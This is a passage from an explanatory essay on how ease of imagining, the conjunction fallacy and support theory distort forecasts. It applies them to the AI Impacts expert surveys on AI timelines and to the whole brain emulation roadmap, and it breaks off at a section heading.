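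The participants were 227 psychology students taking a real exam. Some took part 28 days before the exam, some a few minutes before, and some just after learning their grades. At each point, a control group listed nothing, and each of the other students was asked to list 3 or 12 things that might lead them either to do well or to do poorly (or that might have done so, if they already had their grades). Students found listing 12 things much harder, rating the difficulty at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, against 4.0 for listing 3. Most of those asked for 12 listed fewer, but the average was 9.9.

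Students who took part 28 days before the exam then predicted how much time they would spend studying and how long before the exam they would finish. Sanna and Schwarz averaged the two answers into one figure in days and treated a higher figure as more optimistic. They compared the predictions with a figure of 0.3 days from the control group that reported its actual studying a few minutes before the exam.

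| What students listed 28 days before the exam | Predicted figure, in days |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| 3 ways to do well | 4.7 |
| 12 ways to do well | 1.4 |
| 3 ways to do poorly | 1.1 |
| 12 ways to do poorly | 4.5 |

Students who easily think of three ways to do well stay as optimistic as those who listed nothing, presumably because students think of success anyway. Students who have to hunt for a ninth and tenth way seem to conclude that success is less likely than they thought, and they predict much as if they had been thinking about failure. By contrast, students who struggle to find many ways to fail remain optimistic. Ratings of success in the exam followed the same pattern, averaging 8.2 on an 11-point scale in the control group, 7.0 among students who listed 12 ways to do well, and 6.9 among students who listed 3 ways to do poorly.

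The planning studies could not separate the effect of what people thought about from the effect of how easily it came to mind. When Buehler and colleagues had students connect a prediction with their past, they changed what the students thought about and perhaps also how easily they thought of it. In the exam study, the two had opposite effects on optimism. Students who listed 12 ways to do well had more reasons for optimism than those who listed 3, but they were less optimistic. If the result is right, a forecaster can collect more arguments for an early date and end up predicting a later one because the arguments were hard to find.

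It also casts doubt on the idea that people refuse to accept bad news about their own work. Students who listed three ways to do poorly accepted such news, and their figure fell from 4.4 to 1.1. Writing a full worst case may have failed to move people partly because it was laborious, and the tax readers may have avoided that difficulty because they wrote nothing. This is only a conjecture, and the students' wish to finish early could still be the main explanation. However, Sanna and Schwarz warn that an attempt to correct a forecast can fail when people try to think of more alternatives than come easily.

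The exam study is the most direct experimental evidence in this section that felt ease can change a prediction about time, but it is one small study of when students stop revising. There were only about 13 students in each group 28 days before the exam, and two much larger attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment found no effect. The outcome measure is also odd, because a student gets a higher figure by expecting to finish early, which may be rash, but also by planning to spend more time studying, which is not. The last few ways to do well that students thought of may have been poor ones, so students could have been responding to weak reasons as well as to the difficulty of finding them.

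### Two questions for AI researchers

The closest thing to an experiment on predicted dates for a technology is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led all four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The participants are researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 participants.

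AI Impacts asks participants in two ways when machines will be able to outperform people at everything. Some estimate when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimate when labour will be fully automatable, meaning that for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can.

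AI Impacts collected the answers to the fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports the median dates for tasks from all four surveys, but only the latest median date for occupations. The earlier dates for occupations appear on a prediction-market page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, which cites an appendix of the survey paper. The
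 page's dates for tasks from the 2022 and 2023 surveys are a year later than Portfolio's.

| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

These answers come from only part of the field. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the fourth survey and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also nearly two years old when they appeared, which is a long time in this field. These limitations don't explain why the same population gives two such different dates.

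The dates are hard to reconcile because of how tasks relate to occupations. A surgeon's job consists of tasks: examining patients, deciding whether to operate, operating, talking to the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and the same goes for any other job. So on the natural reading, the moment when machines can do every task cannot come before the moment when every occupation is automatable. For any year y,

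P(all occupations automatable by y) ≥ P(machines can do every task by y)

If the chance for tasks reaches 50% in 2042, the chance for occupations must be at least 50% by then, so the median date for occupations must be 2042 or earlier. The researchers' answers put that date 56 years later. They made the same kind of error as the students who judged words ending in "ing".

Here too, different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and hundreds of people answered each, so differences between the two groups, such as more optimists among those asked about tasks, cannot plausibly explain a gap of half a century in every survey.

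### Is the gap due to ease of imagining?

Ease of imagining might explain the difference in dates. "Every task" is abstract, so a researcher who reads it may picture one very capable program and readily recall recent successes. A researcher who reads "any occupation" may instead think of particular workers, such as plumbers, nurses and judges, and fail to imagine a machine replacing at least one of them. If people treat what they can't imagine as remote, a single such occupation could make the predicted date decades later.

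This is at least consistent with the direction of the gap and with the experiments in which hard-to-picture diseases came to seem less likely. But nobody asked the researchers how easily they could imagine either event. Jobs are concrete and familiar, so someone might find it easier to imagine a machine doing a job than one doing "every task", which would predict the opposite result. Because the explanation could fit either result, the observed gap gives it little support.

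The changes over time offer a slightly better test. Between 2022 and 2024, the task date went from 37 years away to 18, and the occupation date from 142 years away to 74. Over the same period almost everyone became familiar with chatbots, which presumably made it easier to picture a machine doing office work. If the gap between the two dates arose because automated jobs are hard to imagine, we might expect the time to the occupation date to have shrunk by a larger proportion than the time to the task date. Both roughly halved. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since picturing an automated office may not help anyone picture an automated nurse.

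The researchers may have read the questions differently. Someone could take "task" to mean a short, well-defined piece of work, such as translating a page or reading a scan, and think an occupation also involves knowing which task comes next, answering for mistakes and keeping a client's trust. On that reading, machines could do every task long before they could do every job, and the two dates would not conflict. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts says the reason for the large gap is unclear, but differences in the definitions and the questions may contribute. On the present evidence, I think different readings are a more likely explanation than ease of imagining, because they need no special assumption about what researchers find hard to picture. But they explain a gap of 56 years only if many researchers believe that machines will remain unable to do the rest of a job for decades after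 they can do every task, and it is not obvious that researchers believe this.

Obstacles to adoption would also push the occupation date back if researchers took them into account. Firms have to buy the machines and reorganise around them, and governments may forbid machines to prescribe drugs or sentence criminals. The word "occupation" may bring these obstacles to mind, since occupations disappear through hiring and firing. Adoption is irrelevant to the question, which asks when machines *could be built*. But people often answer a related question instead, and a researcher who gave a reasonable date for adoption would give too late a date for the question asked.

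The order and format of the questions may also have affected the answers. Researchers who predicted when labour would be fully automated had first made predictions for several particular occupations, while those who got the task question had not. Thinking about surgeons just beforehand could well make full automation seem further away. This explanation is only partly separate from ease of imagining, because the earlier questions may have their effect by bringing to mind jobs that are hard to imagine automating.

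AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which an event reaches a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that changes in framing produce substantially different answers in expert surveys, and mentions the "full automation" question in making this point. But AI Impacts used both formats for tasks and for occupations, so format alone should shift both dates and leave most of the gap in place. Format may matter more for the size of the gap, because AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's few answers and averages the curves, and a median a century away depends heavily on the curve's shape. This sensitivity might be why the occupation date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the task date moved 2 years earlier.

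AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range as well as a median. It pools the experts' answers to the two questions and reports a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range fairly conveys how uncertain researchers are, but averaging the two sets of answers does not remove the inconsistency between them. They cannot both be right if the questions mean the same thing.

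### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A survey of this size could settle much of the matter if it varied the wording and the order of its questions separately. All the researchers would get the same introduction and format, but a random half would be asked about "every task" and the other half about "every occupation". Within each half, a random group would first predict when particular jobs would be automated. If the predicted dates for tasks and occupations differed only among researchers who answered about particular jobs first, the order of the questions would be responsible.

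After giving a date, all the researchers would say whether machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. If the gap between the task and occupation dates vanished among those who answered yes, different readings of the questions would explain it. To test for the effect of adoption delays, some researchers would be told in advance that they would give two dates, one for when the machines could be built and one for when employers would be using them. If researchers otherwise include adoption delays in the first date, this group should give an earlier one than researchers asked for that date alone, because they can account for the delays in the second.

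The test of ease would borrow its design from Sanna and Schwarz. Some researchers would write down 3 routes by which the last occupations could become automatable, others would write down 12, and all would then give a date. If the felt difficulty of thinking of routes affects predictions, those who wrote 12 should give later dates, despite having more routes to consider. Other groups would read the same lists without the effort of writing them, as readers did in the tax study. If writers of 12 routes gave later dates than readers of the same 12, weak routes could not explain the difference.

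Even that result would show only that how easily people think of ways to reach a technology can change the date they predict for it. To show that ease explains the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations, the experimenters would also have to find that researchers have more trouble thinking of ways to automate every occupation than ways to build machines that do every task, and that the gap narrows when both are made equally easy to think of.

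## Professional forecasters and detailed scenarios

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested the conjunction rule on 115 participants at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

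The first group's average estimate for a break in relations was 0.14%, and the second group's average estimate for both an invasion and a break was 0.47%. Any future with both events includes a break, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in a second question at the congress, and in a similar study of 245 Canadian students:

| Who judged | Outcome | Probability of the outcome alone | Probability with a cause added | Added cause |
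|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | Soviet invasion of Poland |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | Dramatic rise in oil prices |
| Students | Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | Earthquake in California |

These averages are geometric means, so one answer of 50% doesn't outweigh dozens of answers of 0.1%. The forecasters chose from nine categories, starting with "less than 0.01%", 0.1% and 0.5% and ending with "50% or more". The two averages for the diplomatic break are therefore less than one category apart. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but we shouldn't read much into its exact size.

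If anything, the figures understate the inconsistency, because the superpowers could have broken off relations for many reasons other than Poland. If an invasion accounted for half the chance of a break, someone who gave the combination 0.47% should have given the break alone 0.94%, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman call this a conjunction error because each forecaster saw only one version of the question. They reserve the term conjunction fallacy for cases where someone compares the two possibilities directly and still judges the combination more likely. They argue that the separate-groups design may be closer to real life, where an analyst usually thinks about one event at a time and nothing prompts them to compare it with a broader one.

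### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The probability of the combination is

P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break given invasion)

Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance, and if it happens there is a 40% chance of a break. The probability of both is then 0.4%. If there is also a 0.1% chance of a break without an invasion, the total probability of a break is 0.5%. Asking forecasters about an invasion and a break, instead of a break alone, should therefore lower their answer from 0.5% to 0.4%.

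But a forecaster who reads about the invasion can easily imagine it leading to the break, while one who reads only about the break has to think of a reason for it. The added cause makes the story easier to imagine because it supplies that reason, and less probable because it rules out every other reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people are drawn towards the 40%, the chance of the effect given the cause, and do not lower it enough to account for the chance that the cause never occurs.

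Tversky and Kahneman tested how much the causal link mattered with a question about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men. Of 115 students, 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Another 90 students compared the probability that Mr F. had had a heart attack with the probability that he had had one and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%. Mr G. was as likely as Mr F. to be over 55, so the connection between age and heart attacks seems to have caused about half the errors.

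Tversky and Kahneman concluded from other problems that adding a cause makes an outcome seem more likely when the cause explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely itself, and does not come to mind as soon as one hears the outcome. In one problem, students ranked possible findings about a businessman under police investigation. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did.

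Mentioning oil prices may have had a smaller effect than mentioning Poland because the cause was more obvious. Anyone who hears that oil consumption has dropped by 30% will probably think of high prices without being prompted. This difference is the best hint in the Istanbul results that ease of imagining mattered, but Tversky and Kahneman offered the explanation as speculation after comparing only two questions. They did not ask the forecasters how easily they could imagine either event.

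A more charitable reading is that the forecasters in the first group simply did not think of Poland, which was under martial law in July 1982. In that case the scenario gave the second group a useful reminder, and the lower estimate was the mistake. The two averages violate the conjunction rule, so at least one must be wrong, but the rule does not show which. Neither event happened in 1983, but this does not settle the question, since both groups thought a break very unlikely. A technology scenario could similarly improve a forecast by describing a route that the forecaster had overlooked.

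People who write scenarios also have good reasons to include detail. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% may be more useful than one between 3% and 12%, although the second is more likely to be right. The same reasoning could justify the detail in *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI development written as a story. A specific forecast gives readers more to plan for and check, but it is a mistake to take the detail as a sign that the events are likely.

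### Did people misunderstand the question?

Most of the dispute about the conjunction fallacy concerns a character called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of them chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to judging by resemblance, because Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller.

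The other option mentioned feminism, so perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no error. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a scale, which gave the students less reason to read the statements as alternatives. Of these students, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. When the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students judged the feminist bank teller more probable. So this misreading might account for some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

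The idea that forecasters took the question about a diplomatic break to exclude an invasion of Poland cannot explain the Istanbul result. Those who judged the break alone never saw the version that mentioned the invasion, so they had no reason to read the question that way.

The forecasters who were asked about "an invasion and a break" may have misread the question in a different way, as asking how likely a break would be *if* there were an invasion, which is much likelier. Their average of 0.47% looks far too low for all of them to have read it that way, but a minority could have raised the average. If one in five did so and answered 50%, and the rest answered like the other group, the geometric mean would be about 0.45%. The significance test compared the ranks of the answers, which limits the influence of a few very high ones. If the groups were about the same size, one misreader in five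 would probably not have produced so clear a difference on that test.

Tversky and Kahneman tested for this misreading with a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages. Students who committed the fallacy estimated, on average, that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. If the first group had misread their question as the second one, the two averages should have been about the same.

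Medical experts did not seem to misunderstand the question either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, and told them that the patient might have several. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely symptom alone. The researchers asked 62 of the physicians how they had read the question, and 60 said they had assumed that a symptom could occur alongside others.

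The fallacy also appeared in a bet that did not use the word "probable". A die had four green faces and two red ones, and students would win $25 if the sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without the first green. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, the shorter one does too, so the longer one was the worse bet.

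The conjunction fallacy is easier to reduce than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes it sound in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He says that it has survived every experiment meant to disprove it, and he applies the Istanbul result to forecasts of the future in general. The experiments do rule out any single misreading as the whole explanation. But in the heart-attack problem, the share of students who committed the fallacy depended on the question. It was 65% when they estimated percentages, 31% when they first estimated what percentage of the men were over 55, and 25% when they instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. With both changes, it was 11%. Training also helped. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy when they rated both statements about Linda.

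Most people can follow the conjunction rule once they see that one group contains the other. The Istanbul forecasters had no such help, and neither does someone reading a single scenario about a new technology. The evidence still supports the claim that a story can seem more probable than its own ending when people judge the two separately. The Istanbul evidence on professional forecasters is limited to two questions and 115 people, so we can be more confident that the error occurs than about how large it usually is.

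### The parts and the whole

If the first group in Istanbul gave too low an estimate because it overlooked Poland, the problem was the general question, which covered every possible cause but named none. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) addresses such cases by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

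In the theory, a person weighs the evidence for a hypothesis H against the evidence for an alternative A. The judged probability is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s(H) is the support for H, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and s(A) is the support for the alternative. Unpacking means replacing a general possibility with a list of the particular ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler assume that this can raise support but not lower it:

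s(H) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂) + … + s(Hₙ)

where H₁ to Hₙ are the particular ways in which H could happen. A list may remind people of possibilities that had slipped their minds, or make them give more weight to possibilities they had already considered.

Suppose a forecaster wonders whether anyone will open a commercial fusion power station by 2050. She finds support of 3 for yes and 7 for no, so she gives it a probability of 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%. Now suppose she considers three ways it could happen. She finds support of 2 for a station that confines its fuel with magnets, 2 for one that compresses it with lasers, and 1 for one that works in some other way. These add up to 5, more than the 3 she found for fusion in general. If the question lists all three, her answer is 5 / (5 + 7), or about 42%.

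If she judges each kind of station separately, the total is higher still. The alternative to the first station using magnets is now "no station, or one of another kind". Listed separately, these possibilities have support of 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, but she is unlikely to list them, and together they may have support of only 8. She gives magnets 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%, and by the same reasoning gives lasers 20%. If the alternative to "some other way" has support of 9, she gives that way 10%. The three estimates add up to 50%, although she gave 30% when judging all the kinds together.

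She might never notice, because she would still give a 70% chance of no station, and 30% and 70% add up to 100%. In support theory, the probabilities of two opposite possibilities always add up to 100%. The total exceeds 100% only when someone divides the possibilities more finely. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, study the part of this excess that comes from lumping the alternatives together, which makes the evidence for them seem weaker than if a person considered them one by one.

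Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found in 1997 that people judged death from homicide "by an acquaintance or by a stranger" more probable than death from homicide, although every killer is one or the other. They also found that people thought a trial more likely to end in "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to end without a guilty verdict. When people consider a trial ending without a guilty verdict, they may well think only of acquittal and forget that juries can fail to agree.

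People may even pay more for insurance that covers less. Yudkowsky describes a 1993 study of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, another would pay $13.90 for both flights, and a third would pay $7.44 for the entire trip. The policy for the entire trip covers everything the other two cover, but a policy for a single flight directs people's attention to an attack on an aircraft, and the words "entire trip" do not.

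### Branches that nobody misses

If a general description brings too few possibilities to mind, people can also be expected to give too little weight to possibilities missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, long before support theory. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery or a defective fuel system, and a final branch for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

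Some participants saw a fault tree for cars from which the researchers had removed several main branches. Suppose the missing branches account for 40 of every 100 failures. Someone who sees the shorter tree should add all 40 to "all other problems", because the cars still fail for the same reasons. But people hardly noticed what was missing, and attributed many of those failures to the branches they could see. Both students and experienced garage mechanics did this.

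Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when a diagram showed it as two branches instead of one, as support theory would later predict. Adding detail to the branches without dividing them had only small effects. So whether a cause appears on the diagram may matter more than how fully it is described.

A list of routes to a new technology resembles the shorter tree, with "some way nobody has thought of" as its last branch. If forecasters treat the list as the mechanics treated the tree, they will give too much probability to the routes they can see and too little to the rest. They may do worse than the mechanics, who could have recalled the missing causes, because forecasters can't recall a route that nobody has yet conceived.

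It is less clear that ease of imagining caused the mechanics' error. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people fail to think of the missing causes. The second is ambiguity. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a missing cause under one of the branches still on the diagram. The third is credibility. Someone who trusts the person who drew the tree may assume that it shows all the important causes. This assumption would often be reasonable, since a mechanic who sees no branch for the starter motor could infer that starter motors rarely cause trouble in these cars. When a recognised expert lists some routes to a technology, readers may neglect other routes for the same reason.

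### When examples make an event seem less likely

Support theory implies that a forecaster could make any technology seem more likely by listing ways to reach it. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) found that some examples can instead make an outcome seem less likely. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, students gave a lower probability to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" than to death from a natural cause, although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

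In the 2001 experiment, 162 British and American students judged events such as whether Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pet. Some students saw only that question. Others had to judge whether she "hates tarantulas or some other types of pets", or whether she hates horses or some other types. Tarantulas are a typical example of a pet that a child might hate, and horses are not. The average probabilities across all the events were:

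| Question | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example in the question | 57.3% |
| Untypical example in the question | 44.6% |
| No example, after memorising a list with the typical one | 55.1% |
| No example, after memorising a list with the untypical one | 55.0% |

Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people who read a general description already have the typical examples in mind, so naming one changes little. They suggest that an untypical example draws attention to an unlikely case, which makes the whole category seem less likely.

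The last two rows do not fit easily with an explanation based on what comes to mind. The students in those groups had spent a minute studying a list of words that included the example, for what they thought was a memory test. The example was therefore fresh in their minds when they made their judgements, but it had no effect. An example apparently has to be part of what people are judging, not just easy to recall. However, the experiment used few events, and the difference between putting an example in the question and putting it in a memory list was not significant when the researchers treated the events, instead of the students, as their sample.

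*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) confirmed that listing typical examples of an event does not change people's estimates of its probability, while listing untypical ones lowers them. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from a disease. Rottenstreich, who had helped to develop support theory, concluded with his colleagues that the theory could not explain these results as it stood. Later researchers found the same pattern when people estimated how long a task would take, so it could affect predicted dates as well as probabilities.

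In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which listing particular cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of those cases anyway. They argue that the extra detail makes the description harder to take in, and that people treat this difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. A scenario can therefore make an event easier to imagine but harder to read about, and these effects push judgements of its likelihood in opposite directions.

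The variety of the examples also affects how likely people think an event is. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants. People thought an Italian businessman more likely to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". The researchers had matched the cities so that the two lists were about equally typical and likely. They suggest that a varied list may bring more of Europe to mind, while three eastern capitals may keep people thinking about the east.

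These results show that unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that even Rottenstreich and Tversky found an increase in only two of the three cases where they had predicted one. An increase seems most likely when the list reminds people of something substantial they had overlooked, as with the hung jury. If a forecaster has missed a promising route to a technology, naming it could raise their estimate. Naming a strange route with little evidence behind it could lower their estimate for the technology as a whole, even though another possible route can never make the technology less likely.

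The finding that separately judged parts add up to more than the whole is more reliable because it does not depend on how a list is worded, but it also has exceptions. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people who had little evidence for either of two opposite possibilities gave them probabilities that added up to less than 100%.

### Experts who worked through many futures

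The political psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for the same excess among specialists. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is best known for a project in which experts predicted political and economic events over almost 20 years. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of each event, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or strengthening it. This forces the probabilities to add up to 100%, so the method cannot show whether experts judge every outcome too likely.

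Tetlock also ran exercises in which experts judged the probability of possible futures for Canada and for Japan and worked through detailed scenarios that led to them. The futures for each country were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises they added up to more. Experts who imagined how a future could come about tended to raise its probability without lowering the others enough.

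The size of the effect depended on how the experts thought. Tetlock divides them into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily criticise their own. According to LeCompte's review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes consistently forecast better than hedgehogs in the main project, and hedgehogs predicted too much change. But the scenario exercises inflated the foxes' probabilities more than the hedgehogs'. Tetlock attributes this to foxes being able to see how almost anything might happen, while hedgehogs dismiss a scenario that conflicts with their big idea.

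This finding suggests that open-minded experts are also susceptible to the effect. It differs from the planning studies, in which students ignored the worst cases they had written, perhaps because most of Tetlock's experts had less at stake in Canada's future than the students had in their essay deadlines.

Tetlock's exercises do not isolate ease of imagining, because an expert who works through a scenario also learns from it and thinks of new reasons to believe it. But they rule out the charitable reading of the Istanbul result, that a detailed scenario reminds experts of a real possibility and they rightly raise its probability. Such reminders cannot justify probabilities that total more than 100%, because raising the probability of one future means lowering that of others. An expert who judges every future can detect the error by adding up the figures, but someone who reads one detailed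 scenario and gives a probability for that one alone has no total to check.

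## Whole brain emulation: why a path that can be pictured looks short

The best-known scenario for whole brain emulation came out of a two-day workshop hosted in Oxford in May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group there. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap for the institute. A reader can follow their path from a preserved brain to a running program.

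Technicians first treat the brain with chemicals that preserve its fine structure, then cut it into pieces small enough for an electron microscope to image. The thinnest axons, the fibres along which neurons send signals, are about 50 nanometres wide or less, so the workshop's participants wanted a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software lines up the images, fills in what the cutting destroyed, traces each neuron from piece to piece, and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The software must then infer how each cell and synapse behaves, including how strongly a synapse passes on a signal and how that strength changes with use. Finally, a computer runs the model, which is connected to a simulated or robotic body.

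Most of these steps are easy to picture because cutting, photographing, tracing lines and running a program are familiar activities. Hardly anyone has inferred how a cell behaves from an image of it, but that step is easy to overlook because "then the software works out how the cells behave" is as short and easy to read as the rest of the description.

A list of steps can also hide how much they differ in difficulty. Sandberg and Bostrom's table of 20 capabilities gives one row each to "noise removal" and "parameter estimation" (working out the numbers that govern how cells and synapses behave). In the text, they describe noise removal as standard image processing and parameter estimation as the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in turning images into a model.

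### Reading behaviour from anatomy

Emulation looks feasible partly because its builders would not have to understand how a brain thinks. According to the roadmap's central hypothesis, they would need only a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. Similarly, someone can copy a book in a language they can't read, provided they can tell the letters from the stains. But nobody is sure which details of a brain an emulation would have to copy.

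Many synapses are "silent", for example. They lack a certain kind of receptor in their membrane and become active only after stimulation. They look the same as active synapses in electron microscope images, so even a perfect wiring map would not show which connections carry no signal. Sandberg and Bostrom took this as evidence against inferring function from these images alone, and suggested adding another imaging method to detect the receptors.

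A neuron's shape is also an uncertain guide to how it fires. For one common type of cell in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, some studies had found a link between shape and firing pattern, while others had not. Some signals also bypass the wiring. Simulations suggested that dopamine released at one synapse could be detected up to 20 micrometres away, after drifting through the fluid between the cells. Researchers knew of more than 200 substances that adjust how neurons respond, and were still discovering new ones.

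Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but by 2008 they still lacked the detailed electrical measurements needed to model how those neurons behave. According to an online guide to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the connectome shows how to connect digital neurons, while recordings of activity show how neurons process information. Slicing a brain and tracing its wiring, the familiar picture of emulation, provides only the connectome.

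### How much detail is enough?

Anyone who describes a brain as "copied cell by cell" assumes the cell is the right unit to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish 11 levels of detail. At level 1, a model represents only what the parts of the mind compute, and at level 4 it includes individual neurons and when they fire. Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals inside the neurons, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules.

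In an informal poll, workshop participants reached a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that early emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which describe how proteins combine and where they are in the cell.

All these answers depend on scale separation, the roadmap's term for the idea that above some level the finer details stop mattering. Engineers can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, but they can't do the same for a turbulent fluid, because small disturbances in it grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if the brain is like the fluid in this respect, emulation is infeasible. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation is infeasible because it would have to simulate molecules.

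Supporters of emulation disagree about how to achieve it. In an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its then director Luke Muehlhauser contrasted Sandberg's plan to copy low-level detail exactly with that of Kenneth Hayworth, another workshop participant, who relied heavily on a model of high-level thinking. The two plans have the same goal but would need different data.

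The level also determines what the scanner must detect, so a team that chose the wrong level might have to scan another brain. Picturing the steps in a row leaves out the possibility of having to return to an earlier one.

### The date when every step is ready

Suppose emulation has three steps (scanning, turning the scan into a model, and running the model), and each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. It is tempting to conclude that emulation is due around 2050. But if the steps are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is

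0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5%. Seven times out of eight, at least one step is still missing. In general, if F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) are the chances that each step is ready by year t, then

P(all ready by t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t)

and the median date for emulation is the year in which this product reaches 0.5. With three equally hard steps, each must by then have a chance of about 79%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 0.5.

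How many years this adds depends on how uncertain the date of each step is. If each date follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the results are:

| Independent steps | Chance that all are ready by 2050 | Median date for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2050 |
| 2 | 25% | 2058 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2062 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2068 |
| 20 | About one in a million | 2077 |

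The last row shows how far a plan can slip even when nobody has been optimistic about any single step. It is not a forecast based on the roadmap's 20 capabilities, since some of those were nearly ready in 2008 and many will develop together. A forecaster who gives the date of a typical step as the date of the whole may have done so because the story is easy to picture, but may also have anchored on the 50% and adjusted too little, as people probably did in Bar-Hillel's marble bets.

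### Steps that succeed or fail together

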